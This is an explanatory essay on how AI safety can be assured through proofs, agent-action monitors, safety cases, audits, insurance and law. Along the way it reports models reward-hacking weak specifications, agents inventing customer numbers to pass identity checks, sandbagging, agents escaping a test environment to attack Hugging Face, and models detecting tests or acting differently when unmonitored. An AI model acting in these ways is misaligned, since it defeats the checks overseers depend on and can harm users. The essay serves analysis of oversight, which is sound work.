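Tan also trained publicly available models to write proved programs, rewarding them whenever the verifier accepted the result. The score rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent. But some specifications were too weak, and the models had learned to exploit the gaps instead of writing the intended programs. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the models try again after an error, training raised the pass rate from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent.

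The bank's specification has such a gap because it doesn't rule out negative amounts. A customer who sends −£100 to her neighbour raises her own balance by £100 and lowers his by the same amount. The proof is still correct, because her balance never falls below zero, but the specification puts no condition on the neighbour's balance. A better one would require that a transfer never lowers anyone's balance except the sender's.

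Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Klein and colleagues accept that their kernel has whatever bugs its specification has, but they argue that people are more likely to notice a mistake in the specification than in the C code. The specification is simpler to reason about and, when both are written in the same notation, a third as long.

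This answer matters more as AI reduces the work of proving. The abstract specification of seL4 took about four person-months, and the proof took 20 person-years. If AI writes the proof in a week, most of the remaining work is writing and reading the specification. Some of that work is difficult even for experts. Tan mentions a project in advanced mathematics in which a team needed a month just to state the central theorem in Lean. If a developer lets a model write the specification too, the checker can't verify that the specification matches what she wanted.

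### ARIA changes its plan

The Safeguarded AI programme may be the largest attempt this debate has produced to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's funding at £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to have AI do valuable work in areas such as power grids, with a mathematical guarantee of safety. A "gatekeeper" would release an AI system's work only after checking that it met a specification, along the lines of the framework by Dalrymple and colleagues. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

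By November 2025 ARIA had cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop AI systems for this purpose. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the director, says he would probably have selected no team, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for writing and checking proofs.

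ARIA then also dropped its plan for a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It explained that progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper does little to reduce the danger if people can use an equally capable model without one.

Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, also gives a political reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026. She writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become "less likely". The programme, which ends in 2027, now focuses on making society more resilient. A funding call that closed in July invited some teams to build and prove security-critical software and others to attack it. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a proved firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic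 control.

ARIA changed course partly because AI had become better at the technical work and partly because the political plan looked less realistic. A proved firewall is useful even if no AI company cooperates, which is a strong argument for the new plan. But a gatekeeper was supposed to limit what a powerful AI system could do, whereas a firewall protects only the networks behind it. It would not stop the same system from persuading an engineer to give away a password.

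Ammann still wants to extend the tools to physical systems that contain neural networks. One method is to have AI find a certificate that is hard to discover but easy to check. Suppose a controller has to bring a room to 20 degrees, and *e* is the distance from that temperature. If each step at least halves *e*, then *e*² falls to at most a quarter of its previous value, and the room must approach 20 degrees. For a complicated system, a second neural network could learn a quantity to use in place of *e*², and a checker would only have to confirm that it always falls. As with the water tank, the result holds only if the equations describe the real room.

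She expects trust to shift to specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. She also asks in her thesis who should decide what level of risk a specification allows, and how the people affected can have a say. She leaves open how much AI can contribute if it isn't reliable and well aligned. The checker removes the need to trust an AI system's proofs, but people will also rely on AI to draft specifications and point out what they should review.

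In Keystone, one of the new projects, Donaldson and his colleagues want to prove that the software that runs language models works correctly. This software serves many customers on the same graphics card, and a mistake could show one customer's data to another. Its specification is unusually clean because the software has to compute a mathematical formula that gives the probabilities for the next token from the model's parameters and a given text. But those parameters contain whatever the model learned in training, so correct software will reproduce the model's harmful answers as exactly as its harmless ones.

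### Checking an agent's plan before it acts

An agent's actions are easier to regulate than its text, because software has to carry them out. Suppose a bank's agent must verify a customer's identity before it opens her account. A program can check the agent's plan and reject it if "open account" comes before "verify identity". It can also apply this rule while the agent is working and block the forbidden action. Such a program is short, and people could prove it correct.

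*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies of such checks and of how people write the rules. Writing the rules is again the main difficulty. In one test, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. 96.1 per cent of its translations were valid in form, but only 24.8 per cent meant the same as the original. The best specially trained model preserved the meaning in 34.2 per cent. Newer models may well do better, but a translation that looks valid and means something else is dangerous even if such errors are rare, because the check then approves plans that break the intended rule.

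Long plans are another problem, because each added action can multiply the cases to check, as each added neuron can in a network. The survey finds that existing methods handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a realistic programming task may take hundreds. Some tools check a whole workflow before it runs, and one takes less than a second for workflows with up to 5,000 steps. But most agents choose each action only after seeing the result of the last one, so they have no complete workflow to check in advance.

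Monitors that check each action just before it happens avoid this problem, but they can't account for actions the agent hasn't chosen yet. Blocking forbidden actions also doesn't ensure that the agent completes its task. In one study of customer-service tasks, a monitor stopped up to 94 per cent of the forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of the tasks both correctly and safely. When blocked, the agents invented customer numbers to get past the identity check, or got stuck trying. Unfinished tasks count as failures too, so the failure rate doesn't show how often the agents caused harm. The study used only two fairly small models.

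Another system steers the model towards a permitted action instead of just blocking the forbidden one. With it, GPT-5 followed the rules in 100 per cent of cases, up from 83.7, and completed more of its tasks. These results suggest a better design, though Dantas and colleagues give both findings their lowest rating for certainty, as they do for seven of the nine main claims in the field.

They list ten open problems, including groups of agents that cause harm together although each follows its own rules, and attackers who target the checking software. They found no single method that is sound and complete, works on long plans, captures what people mean, and still lets the agent do its job. Better methods may solve some of these problems for actions that a rule can describe. For example, a rule can limit whom an agent emails, how often, and with whose approval. But whether the email misleads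 its reader depends on what the model wrote, which a proof about the software that sends it doesn't cover.

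## Safety cases, audits and law in place of proof

A proof about the software around a model covers only part of what could go wrong. For a whole system, engineers in other industries write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

Britain relies heavily on safety cases, in which an operator argues that its system is safe and somebody else checks the argument for flaws. Nuclear sites need them, and after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government required them for offshore platforms too. Railway operators had to write them from 1994, and the armed forces write them for aircraft.

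Suppose a company wants to sell access to a chatbot. Its top claim is that nobody will cause a pandemic with the chatbot's help in the coming year. It supports this with three further claims:

- Claim 1: the chatbot knows too little to help. In a trial, beginners who used it did no better at growing a harmless virus than beginners who used a search engine. This assumes that the beginners got as much out of the chatbot as a determined criminal would.
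- Claim 2: a filter stops dangerous answers. It blocked 997 of 1,000 dangerous test requests. This assumes that criminals write similar requests and that the filter checks every conversation.
- Claim 3: nobody can steal the model and run it without the filter. Hired hackers tried for six weeks and failed. This assumes that real thieves are no better than the hired ones.

The top claim holds if claim 1 is true, or if claims 2 and 3 are both true. This logic is as strict as a proof's, but inferring the three claims from the evidence requires judgement. A reader could accept every test result and still reject the top claim, for example because someone who tries 1,000 different requests would get about three past the filter.

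A proof can be part of a safety case. The company might prove that its software never sends an answer before the filter has checked it, instead of assuming so. That assumption can easily be false. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had such filters from May 2025 but didn't run them on its contractors' conversations until April 2026.

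A safety case can also be a formality. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official inquiry later found that the document was full of errors and that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

### What happens when models become more capable

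*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, or that it wouldn't try. The fourth kind is for much more powerful systems, where the developer might rely on the advice of another AI system that has earned people's trust.

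Inability is the easiest of these to support, because a system that can't do something in any circumstances doesn't need a filter or good intentions, but it is also the first to fail. If the next version of the chatbot helps beginners grow the virus, claim 1 is false, and the top claim then depends on both the filter and the security of the model's parameters. The company has lost one of its two lines of defence, even if the filter works as well as before.

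In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases for a model whose developers can no longer rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, or that it could deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities (sandbagging). A low score would no longer show that the model lacks an ability, so the sketches have to rely on other arguments.

Safety arguments that rely on controlling a model have a similar weakness, because barriers that contained one model may not contain a more capable one. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and in September another agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions. OpenAI now tests its barriers by having teams of its strongest models attack them. This is sensible, but the test needs to be repeated for every more capable model, and a model might withhold the best escape route in order to use it later.

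A developer needs evidence of how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring to argue that it wouldn't try to cause harm. If the developer relies on an AI adviser, the adviser needs its own safety case.

### What OpenAI asks of itself and others

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring "structured safety documentation" before any frontier model continues with reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a program rewards the model for successful attempts at a task. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that a case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a reactor.

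The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* summarises the guidelines, which cover only reinforcement learning and not the use of the finished model. Under them, developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, track whether a model recognises when it is being tested, and stop a training run if the model does this too often. The programs that grade a model shouldn't see its written reasoning, since the model might then learn to hide its intentions. Developers should keep records that no agent can alter and have a monitor that can pause a run automatically.

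In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the list but doesn't think that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about the method of listing dangers and dealing with each. His worry seems right, because a safety case has to explain why the developer's measures are enough, and a checklist shows only that they were taken. Mowshowitz would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Otherwise a model that constantly tests its barriers would have a clean record until one of them failed.

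OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and again before public release. The company says these requirements slow its releases, and cites GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back. But OpenAI's own staff write and review the safety cases, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

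Later that month, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed shared standards for all developers. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass an agreed level of capability. At the first level, they would have to show that people can still monitor the model. The proposal puts the burden on developers, as Akash wanted in 2023, but sets no standard of proof. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that neither the first level nor the evidence needed to pass it has been defined yet. InfoCom adds that the proposal also leaves enforcement undecided.

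### Anthropic's risk reports and their critics

Anthropic has published arguments detailed enough for outsiders to criticise. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. This was an inability argument, based partly on a survey of how people inside the company used Opus 4.6.

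METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had too few participants and too few possible answers, and METR had learned from earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". The most serious criticism was that Anthropic had asked whether the model could fully automate AI research, when a model that greatly sped up the research without fully automating it could also contribute to a catastrophe.

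METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. But it agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests indicated that the model couldn't do such work, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any important field. The lack of such reports is decent evidence, since people would probably have noticed. The conclusion may well have been correct, but a regulator with only Anthropic's report would have had no good reason to believe it.

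METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developer's work, and found most of the evidence clearly presented but objected to the strength of the reasoning in several places.

The next version covers models up to 15 July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains eight main claims about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment causes a catastrophe from "very low" to "low".

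One of the eight claims is that severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four reasons. Its experience with earlier models and the results of its tests each suggest that such misalignment is unlikely. Its experiments with training methods designed to cause misalignment, and the training methods it actually used, each suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.

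None of these reasons alone makes the misalignment very unlikely, so the claim depends on how they combine. As with repeated tests, four reasons are much stronger than one only if each would fail from a different cause. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could undermine several of the reasons at once.

A reader who wants to keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 also can't tell from the word "low" whether Anthropic's models meet that limit. But critics can say which of the August report's eight claims they reject, which they couldn't do with a bare assurance. The report also includes a review by Claude, which can hardly count as independent because Claude is the model whose safety is in question.

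In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed the ability level Anthropic had set as an early warning. If so, the argument that the models were not capable of causing a catastrophe had started to fail within months of the February report.

### Affirmative safety

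None of this obliges a developer to keep the risk below a fixed level. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a requirement. (Its first author is the Akash who wrote the 2023 post about the burden of proof.) A regulator would list the dangers and set a maximum probability for each, and developers would have to show that their risk stays below each limit. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for losing control of AI systems, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power.

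The paper's list doesn't specify a period for these limits or whether they apply to a single model. This matters because if 100 models each carry an independent risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one causes the disaster is about 10 per cent. A regulator would have to set a total risk limit for all models and divide it among the developers.

Wasil and colleagues cite nuclear power as a precedent. In the United States, the risk of death from a reactor accident must stay below 0.1 per cent of certain other risks. If other accidents kill 1 person in 2,000 each year, the limit for reactors is 1 in 2 million. A 1 in 100,000 risk per year of losing control of AI, if that killed everyone, would expose each person to 20 times that limit. They say their figures are only examples, but the comparison suggests that even their strictest limit is lenient by nuclear standards.

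They would accept several kinds of evidence besides test results. A developer could show that it understands how a model works by predicting what the model will do in new situations. It could also show that it can detect deception. Suppose 100 models give the same answers on a set of tests, but some of them ignore instructions whenever their inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring them. The developer has to find these by examining only the models' internal workings. Finding them would be better evidence than another round of questions, although a model deliberately made deceptive for the test may be easier to detect than one that became deceptive by accident.

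Developers would also have to show that they protect their models from theft and have plans for emergencies. But nobody knows how to turn all this into a figure such as 1 in 100,000. Engineers can calculate how often a reactor's pumps fail from the records of many pumps. There are no comparable records of how well emergency plans work or how reliably developers detect deceptive models, so for now any figure a developer submitted would be based on judgement.

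### How far to trust an audit

A regulator who reads a safety case also needs to know whether the evidence in it is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that outside auditors with access to confidential information check developers' claims. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence people can have in an audit's findings.

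At level 1, which Brundage and colleagues consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. At level 4, they can rule out that the company has deceived them in any way that matters. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies, and say that levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

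The levels measure the quality of an audit, not the safety of a model, so a level 4 audit could establish beyond doubt that a model is dangerous. A level 2 audit may miss something important that a company has hidden, which is a serious gap if the company has billions of dollars at stake.

Audit findings also go out of date when a company changes its model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding and withdrawing it automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For example, if an audit assumes that a filter checks every conversation, a monitor could withdraw the finding as soon as somebody switches the filter off.

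METR's work with Anthropic shows how much an outside review depends on access. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. That month it also gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access similar to that of its own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish its findings without approval, apart from limited redactions. This arrangement is close to what Brundage and colleagues want at level 2.

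Redactions can still restrict how evaluators report their findings. In a separate study, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

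METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it free use of their models. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that some critics doubt its independence because former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind work there and some of its funders belong to the same circles. These ties don't show that its findings are wrong. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning, but a company that dislikes its findings can stop inviting METR back.

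Commercial auditors would have a more direct conflict of interest. Under several proposals in the United States, a state would license private organisations to certify AI developers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would usually choose and pay their certifiers. If an auditor with five customers refuses to certify one of them, it may lose a fifth of its income, and the customer can look for a more lenient auditor. Competition between auditors could therefore lower standards instead of raising them as intended.

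Brundage and colleagues want to limit auditors' conflicts of interest by making auditors disclose financial ties, banning companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and having a public body supervise the auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The Institute for Law & AI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk also pays if the assessment is wrong.

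Suppose a policy covers up to $1 billion of damage. If an insurer thinks the chance of a full claim is 0.5 per cent a year, it needs an annual premium of at least $5 million to break even. If it charges $5 million and the true chance is 2 per cent, it loses $15 million a year on average, so it has a reason to examine the developer carefully. A developer that can show its insurer that it has reduced the risk also pays a lower premium.

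Insurance works well for harms that are common enough to learn from and small enough to pay for. An insurer could undercharge for a 1 in 1,000 risk for decades without finding out. It also has no financial reason to care whether a disaster does $1 billion or $1 trillion of damage, because it pays the same in both cases, and nobody would be left to make a claim after human extinction. Brundage and colleagues mention that insurers are asking governments to let them exclude AI risks, so cover might be hard to get. Insurance therefore removes much of the auditor's conflict of interest for ordinary disasters, but gives little protection against the kind this debate is mostly about.

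### What the law requires

The main laws on frontier models in Europe, California and New York already put some duties on developers:

| Law | Who has the duty | What they must show | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | That they have tested the model, and assessed and reduced its risks | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | A safety framework that they follow, and a summary of their risk assessment for each new frontier model | The public, and a state emergency office for risks from internal use |
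| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A safety framework, and reports of incidents within 72 hours | The public, and a new state office |

None of the three asks for a proof of safety or sets a maximum probability of disaster.

The EU comes closest to asking for a safety case. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, and a code of practice explains how developers can comply. Companies that sign the code must give the AI Office a report on each such model that justifies why its risks are acceptable. But they write the criteria for "acceptable" themselves, in a framework that the AI Office can examine. The burden is on the developer, and the standard is partly the developer's own choice. (All developers of general-purpose models in the EU, including less capable ones, have to document how they built them.)

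California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people, and to follow the procedures they describe. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks. A company could therefore break the law by claiming that a dangerous model is safe, but releasing a dangerous model after honestly describing the danger is not in itself a violation. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company subject to these requirements.

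The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the final version dropped that ban and is much closer to California's law.

Companies have started to write documents for these laws. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices meet California's requirements and the EU's code. It keeps a separate Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. TensorFeed, a technology site, describes the new document as the legally enforceable one.

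Outside audits may come next. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Connecticut has set up a pilot in which the state may approve up to five private certifiers, whose certification would help a developer in court but not fully protect it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors who report to federal officials. Under both the pilot and the bill, developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers or auditors.

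A federal law could also weaken the states' rules. Anthropic drafted its own version of the FRONTIER Act, which leaked in the autumn. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz calls the draft stronger than the original in some ways and weaker in others, and doubts that it would be better than no bill because it would override so much state law. Nathan Calvin, a critic he discusses, says the draft would also make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. If Calvin is right, developers would have to publish their safety arguments, but officials who found an argument unconvincing would usually have to allow the release unless they could make a strong case against it.
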